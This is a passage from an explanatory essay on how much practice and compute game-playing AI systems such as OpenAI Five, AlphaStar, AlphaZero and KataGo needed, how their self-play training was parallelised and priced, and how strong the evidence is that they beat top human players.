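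The most generous simple correction counts a person's every waking hour as practice. At 16 hours a day, a 25-year-old has been awake for about 146,000 hours. OpenAI Five's practice would still equal about 2,700 such lives, and AlphaStar's 65 to 130. A 35-year-old grandmaster has been awake for about 204,000 hours. AlphaZero's practice would equal about 45 of those lives at the grandmaster's average pace, or 860 at four hours a game.

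The correction therefore reduces the ratio for Dota 2 by a factor of 7 to 12. Using OpenAI's shorter second run as well would reduce it to about 450. An hour of ordinary childhood may teach more that is useful in Dota 2 than an hour of playing the game does, but it would have to teach hundreds of times more to close the gap. Accounting for the hand-made reward and the number of heroes raises the ratio again.

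Go is different because the gap is only 50-fold before any adjustment, if the count stops when AlphaGo Zero passed the version that beat Lee. A doubtful conversion rate, derived from Chess.com users, treats each hour of study as 3.61 hours of play. At that rate, a typical grandmaster's study would be equivalent to about eight times their hours of play, and counting it would reduce any ratio based on play alone about ninefold. If Lee's practice had a similar mix, the gap would shrink from 50 to between five and six. Books and teachers could plausibly account for the rest, although counting the 1,600 positions AlphaGo Zero searched per move would widen the gap again.

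Recorded games are harder to count as one person's experience. AlphaZero independently discovered the 12 most common human chess openings, each of which appears more than 100,000 times in an online database. A grandmaster can learn them from a book. Counting 15,000 games that a grandmaster replayed would lower the chess ratio only from 820 to about 640. Counting a million of the games the book draws on would lower it to about 40, but the grandmaster never saw most of those games, and no one knows how much a reader gains from them.

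Some defenders of the programs count evolution as part of human practice. Lake and colleagues agree that people start far ahead of a new network, but leave open how much of that head start is inborn and how much comes from early childhood. Evolution can't be converted into games or hours, so it could account for the whole gap between machine and human practice, however large, or very little of it.

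Counting the whole community's play could reverse the Dota 2 ratio. Berner and colleagues report that the game averaged between 500,000 and 1,000,000 players online at any time from 2013 to 2019. If all of them were in ten-player games, they played 50,000 to 100,000 game-years every year, more than OpenAI Five played in all its training. Some of those people were waiting in menus or watching others, but six years of play would still far exceed the program's total. A professional learns tactics, hero line-ups and shopping lists that this community worked out, though most of its games left no record that anyone could learn from. OpenAI Five also drew on the community through its hand-made reward and shopping lists, so some of that play counts toward the program's experience too.

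## Running centuries of play in days

Dota 2's players put in so many game-years because hundreds of thousands of them play at the same time. OpenAI relied on the same effect, with copies of its program in place of people. The formula is short:

days of play per day of training = number of simultaneous games × speed relative to human play

Dividing the result by 365 gives game-years per day.

OpenAI Five averaged 250 years of play, or 91,250 days, per day of training. Berner and colleagues report that its games ran at about half the speed at which people play, so this rate required about 182,500 games at once. A single copy at that speed would have needed 90,000 years to play the program's 45,000 years of Dota 2. The gain therefore came entirely from running games in parallel. OpenAI chose the slow speed because its machines could then run slightly more than twice as many games at once, which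 raised the total a little.

The figure of 182,500 games at once is an unofficial calculation, but it fits the hardware. The main run used 80,000 to 172,800 ordinary processors (CPUs), depending on the date. OpenAI's second run used 51,200 CPUs and produced about 54,000 versions of the network in 42 days. If it learned from both teams in most games, it needed 62,000 to 69,000 games at once to keep up that rate, or 1.2 to 1.4 per CPU. The same ratio would give the main run between 100,000 and 240,000 games at once.

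AlphaStar's matches ran at roughly human speed, but each of its twelve agents had 16,000 in progress at once, or 192,000 across the league. The training rates that Vinyals and colleagues published imply a speed of 0.6 to 1.2 times normal, depending on whether those rates include repeated data.

AlphaZero had far fewer games in progress, but each was much faster. At the 40 milliseconds per move that Silver and colleagues report, a chess game of 92 moves takes less than four seconds. If each of the 5,000 chips played one game at a time, each game was 160 times faster than a ten-minute game between people, and 3,900 times faster than a four-hour one. A chip that switched between several games would play each one more slowly but finish the same number in total.

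| | Simultaneous games | Speed relative to people | Game-years per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 182,500 | 0.5 | 250 |
| AlphaStar, whole league | 192,000 | 0.6–1.2 | 300–600 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 5,000 | 160–3,900 | 2,200–54,000 |

Chess can be sped up so much because human players spend nearly all of a game thinking, and applying the rules takes almost no computation. Dota 2, by contrast, updates every hero, building and minor unit 30 times per second of play, even when nobody is making a decision.

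### How play becomes a new version of the network

OpenAI Five's training system used separate machines for playing, choosing actions and learning. The CPUs ran only the game. OpenAI loaded a small server program into Dota 2 that sent out the game state and received actions, and packaged the two together so that many copies could run on one machine.

At each decision, a game sent its observations to a pool of graphics chips (GPUs) that held the current network. The GPUs processed about 60 requests at a time, because a batch takes little longer than a single request. The game kept running while it waited for an action, which kept both its own machine and the GPUs busy but meant that each action was based on a slightly old observation.

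Every 256 decisions, or 34 seconds of play, the game sent its record to a separate group of up to 1,536 GPUs that trained the network. Each of these GPUs drew 120 short samples at random from its own store of recent play and calculated how the network should change. The GPUs then averaged their results and all made the same change. After every 32 changes, they published a new version of the network to a central store, which the GPUs choosing actions checked about once a minute.

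AlphaStar's system was similar, with a separate copy for each agent. Each agent played 16,000 matches at once on about 4,200 processor cores. DeepMind ran them on preemptible machines, which a cloud provider can take back at any time. Sixteen groups of chips computed the agent's actions, each for about 1,000 matches, and fetched new parameters every ten seconds from the chips that trained the agent. A central coordinator assigned the opponents for each match.

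AlphaZero used nearly 80 chips to play games for every chip it used for training, because its search ran the neural network many times per move. OpenAI Five ran its network once per decision and used about as many GPUs to choose actions as to train.

### Why more machines help less and less

Each change to a network starts from the result of the one before, so the changes have to happen one after another. Extra machines can only supply more play for each change, which makes that change more accurate.

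Berner and colleagues tested how much larger batches speed up training by training small versions of OpenAI Five for about a week each. They varied the batch, which is the number of moments of play behind each change to the program, and scaled all the machines to match. Raising the batch eightfold, from about 123,000 moments to 983,000, let the program reach a rating of 175 in about 2.5 times fewer changes. Training was faster but used about 3.2 times as much computing (8 ÷ 2.5) to reach the same level. OpenAI estimated that its second run would have taken five months instead of two with the smaller batch.

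Diminishing returns would be expected, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so eight times as much play cuts it only by a factor of 2.8. But the test may understate the benefit for a full run. Larger batches seemed to help more as the program improved, and a rating of 175 is far below the 254 of the version that beat the world champions. The team also didn't adjust the other settings to suit each batch size.

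Old data also slows learning. At first, OpenAI's system collected whole games before learning from them, so some of the play was several hours old, and the network had changed thousands of times since. Updates based on this play were often useless or harmful, because they corrected decisions that the network might no longer make. To measure the effect, the team held data back in a queue. A delay of about eight versions, only a few minutes in a run lasting months, slowed training significantly. The final system therefore sent play in pieces covering 34 seconds of game time. Running games at half speed made the data older, since each piece took more than a minute to play.

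In another test, the system learned only from play by its current version and used each sample at most once. It needed about as many versions as usual to reach a rating of 150 but took nearly three times as long, because the machines had to wait for each other.

Another way to save machines would be to play fewer games and learn from each one several times. OpenAI tested this by cutting the number of game-playing machines to a half, a quarter and an eighth while keeping the same number of learning GPUs, and training slowed by half or stalled. Doubling the number of game-playing machines worked slightly better than the normal setting, although the system then discarded almost half of the play. Because the GPUs drew samples at random, they used some moments twice and others never, even when the supply of play exactly matched what they could process. CPUs were a fairly cheap way to provide the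 extra games.

### Simulators on graphics chips

In OpenAI Five's system, data had to travel between the CPUs and the GPUs at every decision. A simulator written for a GPU avoids this by running thousands of games in lockstep on the same chip as the network. Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA did this for simulated robots in *Isaac Gym* (2021), and reported training 100 to 1,000 times faster than with a simulator on CPUs. According to *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025), this approach cut training on many robot tasks from days or weeks on thousands of CPU cores to hours on one GPU.

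The same formula applies on a single chip. *SmallSatSim* (2026) simulates small robots in microgravity on one NVIDIA A100. A single copy runs 225 times faster than real time. With 4,096 copies, each runs only 134 times faster, but together they produce 547,000 seconds of simulated time per second. Individual copies can also run slower than real time, as OpenAI Five's games did. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) simulates a million cars on an RTX 3080, a graphics card for gaming PCs. Each simulated car runs at 0.3 times real time, so together they produce 300,000 seconds of simulated time per second.

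The speedup depends on how many copies run at once. In *ReForge* (2026), which trains programs that manage video streaming, the GPU simulator was slower than the CPU one with 64 copies and still slower with 256. The flight simulator in *FALCON-S* (2026) peaks at 73.6 million steps (updates of the simulated world) a second with about 262,000 copies, then slows a little at a million because it can't move data to and from memory any faster.

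*Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026) shows how cheap it has become to write such simulators. An AI coding agent rewrote Pokemon Showdown, a battle simulator with more than 100,000 lines of code, to run on a GPU, at an estimated cost of about $6. Training went from 681 steps a second to 15.2 million on an RTX 5090, and trained programs did equally well in the old and new versions. Because all the copies of the game must perform the same operations together, the new simulator calculates the effects of all 1,370 possible moves at every step and keeps only the one it needs. Some programs don't suit a GPU. The agent kept a Game Boy emulator on CPUs because the emulator has to reproduce the original machine's operations in sequence, and training became only 1.5 times faster.

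PufferLib, a popular open-source library, instead runs its games on CPUs, in very fast code. Its developers report in *PufferLib 3.0* that it trains small networks on arcade games at 2 to 4 million steps a second, and larger ones on harder games at 500,000 to a million. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving simulator built with PufferLib, and *PlayTrain* (2026) describes a rival system for small games written by language models. The table also includes Brax and MJX, two GPU physics simulators, both running the same simple two-legged robot.

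| Game or task | Hardware | Steps a second, simulation alone | Steps a second, with learning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon battles | One RTX 5090 | 500 million | 15.2 million | Karten and colleagues |
| Robot in MJX, about 32,000 copies | One RTX 5090 | 1.6 million | – | Karten and colleagues |
| Robot in Brax, about 4,000 copies | One RTX 5090 | 160,000 | – | Karten and colleagues |
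| Generals.io | One H200 | 42.8 million | About 17,000 (estimated) | Straka and colleagues |
| 24 small games | Four H100s, 92 CPU cores | – | 1.07 million | *PlayTrain* |
| Driving | One GPU | – | 300,000 | Cornelisse and colleagues |

Running 182,500 games of Dota 2 at half speed produces about 680,000 decision steps a second. One graphics card now exceeds that rate in simple games, but each step of Dota 2 takes much more calculation, and the networks that play the simple games are far smaller than OpenAI Five's.

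Simulation speed alone is a poor guide to how long training will take. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a later NVIDIA framework, therefore calculates speed by dividing the number of steps by simulation and learning time combined. The Generals.io program's simulator could play about 59,000 game-years a day on one GPU at full speed. In the actual run, the program played 2,048 games at once on four GPUs and completed 39,000 rounds of training in seven days, which comes to about 650 game-years, or 93 a day. Running and adjusting the network took nearly all the time.

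This reverses the balance between simulation and learning in OpenAI Five's training. Straka and colleagues could discard three-quarters of the play and train only on the moments whose outcomes differed most from the network's forecasts. This halved the time per round, and after 24 hours the programs that discarded some of their play were 150 to 250 Elo points stronger than those that used it all. Larger networks shift the balance further toward learning. Karten and colleagues trained a network of 200 million parameters, somewhat more than OpenAI Five had, and found that their fast single-player simulators took up 4% or less of training time.

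### What the game has to allow

Berner and colleagues suggest that their methods can solve any continuous contest between two opposing teams if hundreds of thousands of copies of it can run in parallel, which is not possible for many tasks.

Practice at this speed is impractical against human opponents. For OpenAI Five to practise against people at 250 game-years a day, 91,250 matches would have had to run around the clock, each with five human players. That would have taken about 456,000 people at any moment, between half and nine-tenths of the number typically playing Dota 2 online at the time. The Generals.io program played roughly 56 million games against itself in a week, if those games averaged 730 turns. It then took two months to play 1,147 rated games online, mostly against people, even with two accounts.

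The task also can't depend on anything physical, such as a motor that takes a second to turn. Extra robots would add practice as extra games do, but each one has to be built and maintained. Simulating the robots removes the delay, though the simulation may not match the real world closely enough.

Simulated tasks can take too much computing power to run in many parallel copies. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes training a simulated robot to do housework. Six simulators sharing one RTX PRO 6000, a powerful workstation card, ran at a combined 33 steps a second, or 1.11 times real time. Part of the computation goes to rendering the robot's camera images, and at full resolution each simulator needed 14 to 15 gigabytes of the card's memory. OpenAI Five avoided the rendering because it needed no images. At the robot simulators' speed, 250 game-years a day would take about 82,000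 cards.

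## Pricing superhuman Go, from AlphaZero to KataGo

Housework is expensive to practise because simulating the robot takes so much computation, whereas simulating Go takes very little. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that its software needed about 1.2 microseconds to apply the rules to a move, while choosing a practice move took one graphics chip about a second. Nearly all the cost of learning Go therefore comes from running a neural network inside a search, and that cost has fallen a long way since 2017.

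The table shows the compute used by the main runs in chip-years (one chip running for a year). Several entries are unofficial calculations from the published number of chips and days.

| Run | Chips | Length | Chip-years | Games | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero Go, 2017 preprint | 5,000 TPUs | 34 hours | 19 | 21 million | Passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours |
| AlphaZero Go, 2018 *Science* paper | 5,000 TPUs | 13 days | 178 | 140 million | Passed AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours |
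| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100s | 13–14 days | 74 | 17 million | Above a prototype that beat professionals 20–0 |
| Leela Zero | Volunteers' graphics cards | Just over 2 years | Unknown | 21 million | Last networks above ELF OpenGo |
| KataGo, June 2019 | Up to 28 V100s | 19 days | 1.4 | 4.2 million | Won about 60% of games against ELF OpenGo |
| KataGo, 2020 | 28–46 GPUs | 157 days | 18 | – | About 1,000 Elo above the 2019 version |
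| KataGo, public run | Volunteers' graphics cards | Since November 2020 | Unknown | 93 million | Higher still |

Wu puts AlphaZero's Go training at about 41 chip-years, which matches neither of the runs in the table. His figure equals 5,000 chips running for three days, so he may have combined AlphaZero's hardware with the three-day length of AlphaGo Zero's short run.

Chip-years on different chips aren't equivalent either. If each of AlphaZero's TPUs chose one move at a time, it ran 800 simulations in 200 milliseconds, or 4,000 per second. Each of ELF OpenGo's V100s, which are NVIDIA data-centre graphics chips, ran about 1,600 per second. On that assumption, a TPU did about 2.5 times as much work as a V100, and the 19 chip-years of the 2017 run come to roughly 48 V100-years.

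### Facebook's copy and the volunteers' copy

DeepMind released neither AlphaZero's code nor its trained networks, so Tian and colleagues at Facebook rebuilt the program in order to study it. The full run took 16 days and 20 million games, but Wu counts 13 to 14 days because the team picked its final network from about 86% of the way through. The team considered the program superhuman after nine days, or about 49 chip-years and 11 million games.

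An earlier prototype won all 20 games against four professionals from the world's top 30. The team changed the code while training it, so nobody can repeat the run. The final network never played the professionals but was about 150 Elo stronger than the prototype.

Facebook's experiments also showed that a small change in the training procedure can save a lot of computation. AlphaZero dropped the test games that AlphaGo Zero required of each new network and always used the latest one. Tian and colleagues trained a small network each way for 12 hours on equivalent hardware, and the one trained AlphaZero's way beat the other 100 games to 0. But they could not save much by training longer on the same games. Training suffered when they produced far fewer than ten new games for each update to the network, probably because the network began to memorise old games.

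In *Zero performance*, a post to the mailing list for Go programmers, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto (2017) calculated how long AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run would take on one high-end gaming card. The card needed 9.3 seconds for a self-play move that took DeepMind 0.4 seconds. At 200 moves a game, 29 million games would take about 1,700 years. He asked readers to tell him that he had missed a factor of 100 somewhere. He also mentioned a figure of $25 million from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, but had found no explanation of how Hassabis arrived at it.

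Pascutto expected the work to take 20 years even with 80 volunteers, but he released his program, Leela Zero, five days later. Its code page repeats the estimate of 1,700 years and invites people to join a public effort to redo the training.

The project beat that estimate partly by starting small. In the mailing-list thread, programmers suggested a smaller network and shorter searches, which Pascutto reckoned would cut the computation by a factor of 32. He added that games played by a small network could later train a larger one. Leela Zero's networks grew in stages to 40 blocks of layers, the size of AlphaGo Zero's larger network, and volunteers often had more than 500 machines playing at once.

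Leela Zero's run lasted just over two years. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) used the project's last 2 million games, starting from game number 19,000,000, which puts the total at about 21 million. Leela Zero reached its final strength partly by learning from games played by ELF OpenGo's stronger networks. The exact amount of computation it used can't be calculated because the volunteers' hardware varied. By Wu's rough measure, Leela Zero needed about ten times as much computation as KataGo to reach the same strength, or roughly 14 V100-years.

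### What KataGo changed

David Wu developed KataGo at the trading firm Jane Street, which paid for the chips. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learns from scratch, but it starts with a small network that takes little compute to run, and trains the next larger network on the same games until the larger one catches up. Wu also made five changes to how the program learns.

**Varying the search effort.** AlphaZero's network learns to predict both good moves and the winner, and the two need different training data. Each game produces only one result, so learning to predict the winner takes many games, even if they are fairly quick. Learning better moves takes deep searches, because a short search mostly reproduces the network's existing predictions. AlphaZero used 800 simulations for every move as a compromise. KataGo instead chooses a quarter of its moves at random for a full search of 600 simulations,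 later 1,000, and plays the rest after only 100, later 200. It learns moves only from the full searches. With the later settings, it averages 400 simulations a move, so it plays 2.5 times as many games as it would if it searched every move fully.

**Pruning the move targets.** The noise that both programs add to their searches can still miss a good move, because the move may look bad on its first visit and the search then drops it. KataGo therefore guarantees each move that the search has tried a minimum number of visits,

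n = √(2 · P · N)

where P is the move's probability after the noise and N is the total number of visits so far. A move with a probability of 2% gets about five visits out of 600. Most of these moves really are bad, and copying the visit shares, as AlphaZero does, would train the network to give them some probability. KataGo subtracts the forced visits before training unless the search found that the move deserved them.

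Besides the winner, KataGo predicts the final score and which player will own each of the board's 361 points at the end. Suppose a program loses a game because it misjudged one corner. If it learns only from wins and losses, training has to work out the cause from many such games. KataGo's ownership error is largest in the misjudged corner, so training corrects that part of its judgement directly. Wu thinks the idea applies outside Go whenever a result is the sum of smaller results that a program can observe.

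KataGo's network also learns to predict the move the search will choose for the opponent's next turn. KataGo never uses this prediction when it plays, but training on it gets more learning out of searches already run and discourages the network from memorising particular positions.

A standard Go network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so information needs many layers to cross from one side to the other. But a fight in one corner can depend on a threat in another. At several layers, KataGo computes the average and maximum of certain signals over the whole board and feeds them back to every point. This also helps the network account for who is ahead, since strong players prefer simple moves when winning and complicated ones when losing.

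KataGo also receives some information that AlphaZero had to learn, such as which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder. ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders, so this is useful human knowledge, even though Wu gave KataGo no human games.

### What each change was worth

Wu tested the changes by leaving out one at a time in training runs of about two days, then compared all the resulting programs with the full version over about 147,000 games. The last column shows how many times longer training would have to be without each change to reach the same rating.

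| Change left out | Elo after about 2 days | Training time for the same strength |
|---|---|---|
| None (full KataGo) | 1,329 | 1.00 |
| Varying search effort | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Forced visits and pruning | 1,276 | 1.25 |
| Pooling across the board | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1,139 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1,168 | 1.55 |

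Wu also tested five fixed simulation counts, from 100 to 600, and the varied search beat them all.

Multiplying the factors gives about 9.1. The four changes Wu regards as general account for a factor of 3.6, and the two he regards as specific to Go account for a factor of 2.6. The multiplication assumes that the changes don't overlap, and the runs were short. Wu suspects that 9.1 is too low, because several of the changes were becoming more useful as training went on.

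The total saving in computation against ELF OpenGo was much larger, about fifty-fold. Wu attributes some of the difference to software and implementation. He did not have the thousands of chips needed to rerun ELF OpenGo's training for an exact comparison. In direct matches between the final programs, KataGo won 239 of 400 games when both used 1,600 simulations a move, and 246 and 254 of 400 under two settings that gave both the same time.

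### Fifty times less computing, but only a few times fewer games

The fifty-fold figure is a reduction in computation. The reduction in games was smaller. KataGo played 4.2 million games, about a quarter of the 17 million that ELF OpenGo needed and a fifth of the 21 million in AlphaZero's 2017 Go run. AlphaGo Zero's short run in 2017 had already used only 4.9 million.

The rest of the saving came from using less compute per game. KataGo used 53 times fewer chip-years than ELF OpenGo and played 4 times fewer games, so each game took about 13 times fewer chip-years. In an unofficial breakdown of that difference, averaging 400 simulations a move instead of 1,600 accounts for a factor of 4. Starting with small networks accounts for about 1.7, using Wu's formula for the compute each network size needs. The remaining factor of about 2 covers everything else, including more efficient software and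 playing at least half the games on boards smaller than 19 by 19.

Saving computation can even mean playing more games. The varied search is meant to produce extra games with little computation, so it makes sense only where a game requires nothing but chip time.

KataGo still played far more games than a person does. By Wu's rough ratings, it reached the level of a strong amateur after 400,000 games and a strong professional after 1 million, and was superhuman by 2.5 million. It needed about 20 times Lee Sedol's estimated 50,000 games to reach strong professional level, and played 84 times as many in the whole run. Adjusting for the smaller boards lowers both ratios by only about a fifth. Tian and colleagues similarly found that ELF OpenGo needed "orders of magnitude more games" than professionals to play as well.

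### The price in dollars

This unofficial conversion assumes that a V100 rented for $3 an hour in 2019, roughly the list price at the large cloud companies. The 2026 price comes from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026). Braun paid $43.20 to rent eight gaming cards for two and a half days, or 9 cents per card per hour. The conversion also assumes that each of his cards, an RTX 4070 SUPER, does about as much of this work in an hour as a V100, which is plausible but untested.

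| | Chip-hours | At $3 an hour (2019) | At $0.09 an hour (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo, to its final network | 648,000 | $1.9 million | $58,000 |
| KataGo, whole 2019 run | 12,300 | $37,000 | $1,100 |
| KataGo, to barely superhuman | 2,000 | $5,900 | $180 |

The last row uses KataGo's published history of its training runs. An earlier run, in February 2019, stopped at a level the project calls "just barely superhuman", and the June run passed that level after three and a half days. At 50 cents an hour in 2026 instead of 9 cents, the whole June run would cost about $6,100 and its first three and a half days about $1,000.

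Even $1,100 would be a low price for a program that beat the one Facebook trained on 2,000 chips. But none of these prices includes Wu's work, the failed experiments or the February run, and someone repeating the training today would also start with working code.

### KataGo since 2019

The 2020 run took 12 to 14 days on 28 GPUs to pass the version that had taken 19 days in 2019, using about one GPU-year of computing instead of 1.4. The project then kept going for 157 days and gained about 1,000 Elo points over the 2019 version, with both using the same number of simulations per move. The extra strength took about 13 times as much computing as the 2019 run. It also relied on larger, slower networks, so the gain would be smaller at equal thinking time.

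A public run followed in November 2020, with volunteers generating the games on their own machines. By April 2026, KataGo's status page listed 93.4 million training games from 1,385 people, with more than 300,000 new games arriving each week. As games became cheaper to generate, the project produced more of them, and that total is more than four times the number in AlphaZero's 2017 Go run and about 1,900 times Lee Sedol's estimated total.

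Some recent progress needed few new games, however. In March 2026, a contributor known as hzy, supported by the company ZhiziGo, trained a network mostly on games that volunteers had already played, using a different method of adjusting the network. It became the strongest network with a reliable rating on the project's site.

By 2022, KataGo was far stronger than any human player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that the latest network at the time, given 512 simulations a move, would have an Elo rating of about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human player. A 600-point lead means an expected score of 97%. Without search, the same network played at the level of a weak professional. The estimate is less certain than a result against people because it adds the gain from search, which researchers measured in games between KataGo networks, to the rating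 of the network alone. The estimate also doesn't hold against opponents trained to exploit KataGo's weaknesses.

### Chess on eight gaming cards

Hobbyists and single researchers can now attempt their own versions of AlphaZero. Wu reported that several people had used his code to train Go programs from scratch to strong or top amateur level in days on a single GPU. *Run 2023-1-6* (2023), a training log for a Go program called Sayuri, records that after 710,000 training games, the program won 23 of 40 games against an early Leela Zero network, which was still well short of superhuman.

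Bertil Braun's September 2026 study is a more ambitious example, in chess. He trained a program from random play in two and a half days on the eight rented gaming cards, using 480 card-hours and 3.25 million games. AlphaZero's chess run used 45,000 TPU-hours and 44 million games. Braun's program ran an estimated 100 billion simulations, against about 2.8 trillion for AlphaZero.

The finished program rated 3,251 with 100,000 simulations a move, which took an estimated five seconds or less. Braun measured this rating only in matches against Stockfish 13, whose search was limited to a fixed size, on a scale calibrated for such matches, so it isn't directly comparable with a grandmaster's rating. It is also about 400 points below the top of that scale. The program never played AlphaZero, so it is unknown how much of the saving would remain at equal strength. The $43.20 excludes the experiments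 that led to the final design.

Braun's chess program used several ideas from KataGo, including the small starting network and pooling across the board, but varying the search effort did not help. The quick searches used 43% of all simulations, and the program did not learn moves from them. Because chess games are shorter than Go games and often have clearer results, the program was already learning to forecast the winner and benefited less from the extra games.

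Other attempts to save computing backfired. An early version searched long endgames only briefly and left them out of training, because they seemed to offer little to learn. It then often failed to win positions where it had a clear advantage. Between 27% and 32% of games reached the maximum length without a result, and the next version was trained on the program's unreliable estimates for those games.

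Braun also made a later version stop searching once further search seemed pointless. This skipped about 14% of its simulations, but each training cycle finished only about 3% sooner, because the cards were training the network at the same time and the skipped simulations had rarely delayed that training.

Braun's program still learns slowly by human standards. Its 3.25 million games cost about as much as a video game, but they are about 60 times as many as the middle estimate for a grandmaster's career.

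### Whether the expense still counts against these methods

In 2017, learning Go by self-play took so much practice that only a rich laboratory could afford it, and then only as a demonstration, but this soon changed. KataGo's fifty-fold saving over ELF OpenGo did not come from faster chips, since both trained on V100s and their papers came out in the same year. Cheaper hardware then cut the price by perhaps another factor of 30. Training can now cost less than a month of a programmer's time, even if the learner still uses its experience very inefficiently.

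Cheap training in Go doesn't mean that other tasks will become cheap in the same way. Wu could save a lot in Go because almost all of the cost came from the neural network. About 30% of OpenAI Five's training budget went to processors that ran Dota 2 itself, so even a free neural network would have cut the total only about threefold.

The number of games matters much more when each one costs money beyond the computing. Suppose each practice game also required a dollar's worth of something outside the computer, such as a person's time or wear on a machine. KataGo's 4.2 million games would then cost $4.2 million, and the chips would add about $1,100 at the 2026 price. Of the savings since 2017, only the four- or five-fold reduction in games would lower that total much.

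## Checking that the machines outplayed the best people

A low price for superhuman Go means little unless the programs really are better than the best people, and writers use the word "superhuman" for several different kinds of evidence. A victory is more convincing if it passes five tests:

- The opponents were the best people at the game, or programs that reliably beat those people.
- The match had enough games to make luck an unlikely explanation.
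- The rules were the ones under which the human players normally compete.
- The program could not act much faster or more precisely than a person, or see things that a person could not.
- People could play the program again and again, looking for weaknesses.

A program exactly as good as its opponent wins a two-game match 2–0 a quarter of the time, and one that wins only 22% of its games still does so about one time in twenty. A program would have to win about 74% of its games to have the same one-in-twenty chance of a 10–0 result. A program can also beat every opponent the first time they play and still have a weakness that someone finds after many games, so repeated play has to be tested separately.

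### AlphaZero against Stockfish

DeepMind has published no match between AlphaZero and a person, so the argument that it is superhuman at chess relies on comparisons with other programs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess programs improved steadily over the next two decades, and AlphaZero then beat Stockfish, one of the best.

DeepMind's 2017 preprint reported that AlphaZero played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. That is a lead of 100 points by the Elo formula. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected to the settings. Both programs had a fixed one minute for each move, so Stockfish could not use its code for deciding when to spend extra time on a position. It ran on 64 processor threads with only one gigabyte of memory for positions it had already analysed, which he considered far too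 little. The version was also a year old. Other critics complained that Stockfish had no opening book (a library of prepared first moves) and that AlphaZero ran on more powerful hardware.

The match in the 2018 *Science* paper addressed most of these complaints. Silver and colleagues gave each program three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move, and ran Stockfish on 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship it had won in 2016. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Its lead was about 52 Elo points, half the earlier figure, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%. Romstad had predicted more draws under normal conditions, so the old settings probably did exaggerate AlphaZero's advantage, but AlphaZero still won clearly. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book.

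The complaint about hardware can't be fully settled, because Stockfish can't use TPUs and AlphaZero depends on chips like them. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

The evidence is a little weaker in shogi, because the best shogi programs had only recently begun to beat human champions when AlphaZero won 91% of its games against Elmo. In Go, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, which was far stronger than the program that beat Lee Sedol.

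This reasoning assumes that a program would beat the best people if it beats another program that beats them. The assumption very likely holds in chess, where people are so far behind Stockfish, but KataGo's defeats, described below, show that it can fail. Outsiders have also never played AlphaZero repeatedly, because DeepMind didn't release it.

### OpenAI Five against OG and the public

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, but two games are too few to show by themselves that it was the stronger team.

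OG also had to play a reduced version of the game in which they were champions. Professionals choose from 117 heroes, but Berner and colleagues supported only 17. Two teams can choose heroes in about 2.2 × 10^16 ways from the full list, against 4.9 million from the short one. Many of those line-ups are nearly alike, so the counts exaggerate the loss of variety, but OG could not use what they knew about the other 100 heroes. OpenAI also removed three items and a power-up that let a player control several units at once, to avoid the extra technical work. The program had practised this reduced game for the equivalent of thousands of years, while OG were used to the full one.

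Reaction speed was a smaller issue, since OpenAI Five took 217 milliseconds on average to react to events and people typically take about 250 to react to something they see. But the program received everything its team could see at every decision, whereas a person has to move the view around the map and click on units to read their details.

Five days after the match, OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins the human team abandoned the game, sometimes as soon as the two sides had chosen their heroes. Leaving out the abandoned games lowers the win rate only to 99.0%. But anyone could enter, and beating ordinary players 99% of the time is weak evidence that the program could beat the best ones.

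OpenAI Five's losses are more informative than its wins. Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 beat it, some more than once, in a total of 42 games. OpenAI switched the program off the day after the event ended, which left players little time to share what had worked and see whether others could repeat it.

### AlphaStar's clicks and its rating

In December 2018, AlphaStar won its first matches 5–0 against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and 5–0 against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, who was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. TLO normally plays another race, Zerg, but had to play Protoss because AlphaStar had been trained only on games between Protoss players. All ten games were on one map. In each series, DeepMind used a different agent from its league for every game, so a player who spotted a weakness in one game faced a different opponent in the next.

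This version of AlphaStar could read the details of every visible unit on the map at once, while a person sees one screenful at a time and has to move the camera. After the two series, DeepMind spent seven days training a prototype that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in an exhibition game. One game against a prototype with so little training doesn't prove that AlphaStar won the earlier matches because of its wider view.

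Players also argued about clicking speed. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicks, because it averaged 277 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. Critics replied that averages don't show what happens in a battle, and that people inflate their totals with repeated clicks that do nothing and, in TLO's case, with keys that fire rapidly when held down. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's rate of *effective* actions sometimes peaked above either player's. It also acknowledged that the program's clicks may have been more precise. The critics were right that the averages didn't settle the question, because a few seconds of fast, exact control can decide a battle between equal armies.

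For the version in *Nature*, DeepMind agreed tighter limits with professional players and Blizzard. AlphaStar had to use a camera and could make at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. It also took about 110 milliseconds to carry out an action, on top of the average wait of 370 milliseconds between looks at the game. Vinyals and colleagues give these figures for its online games, using the game's own count of actions per minute:

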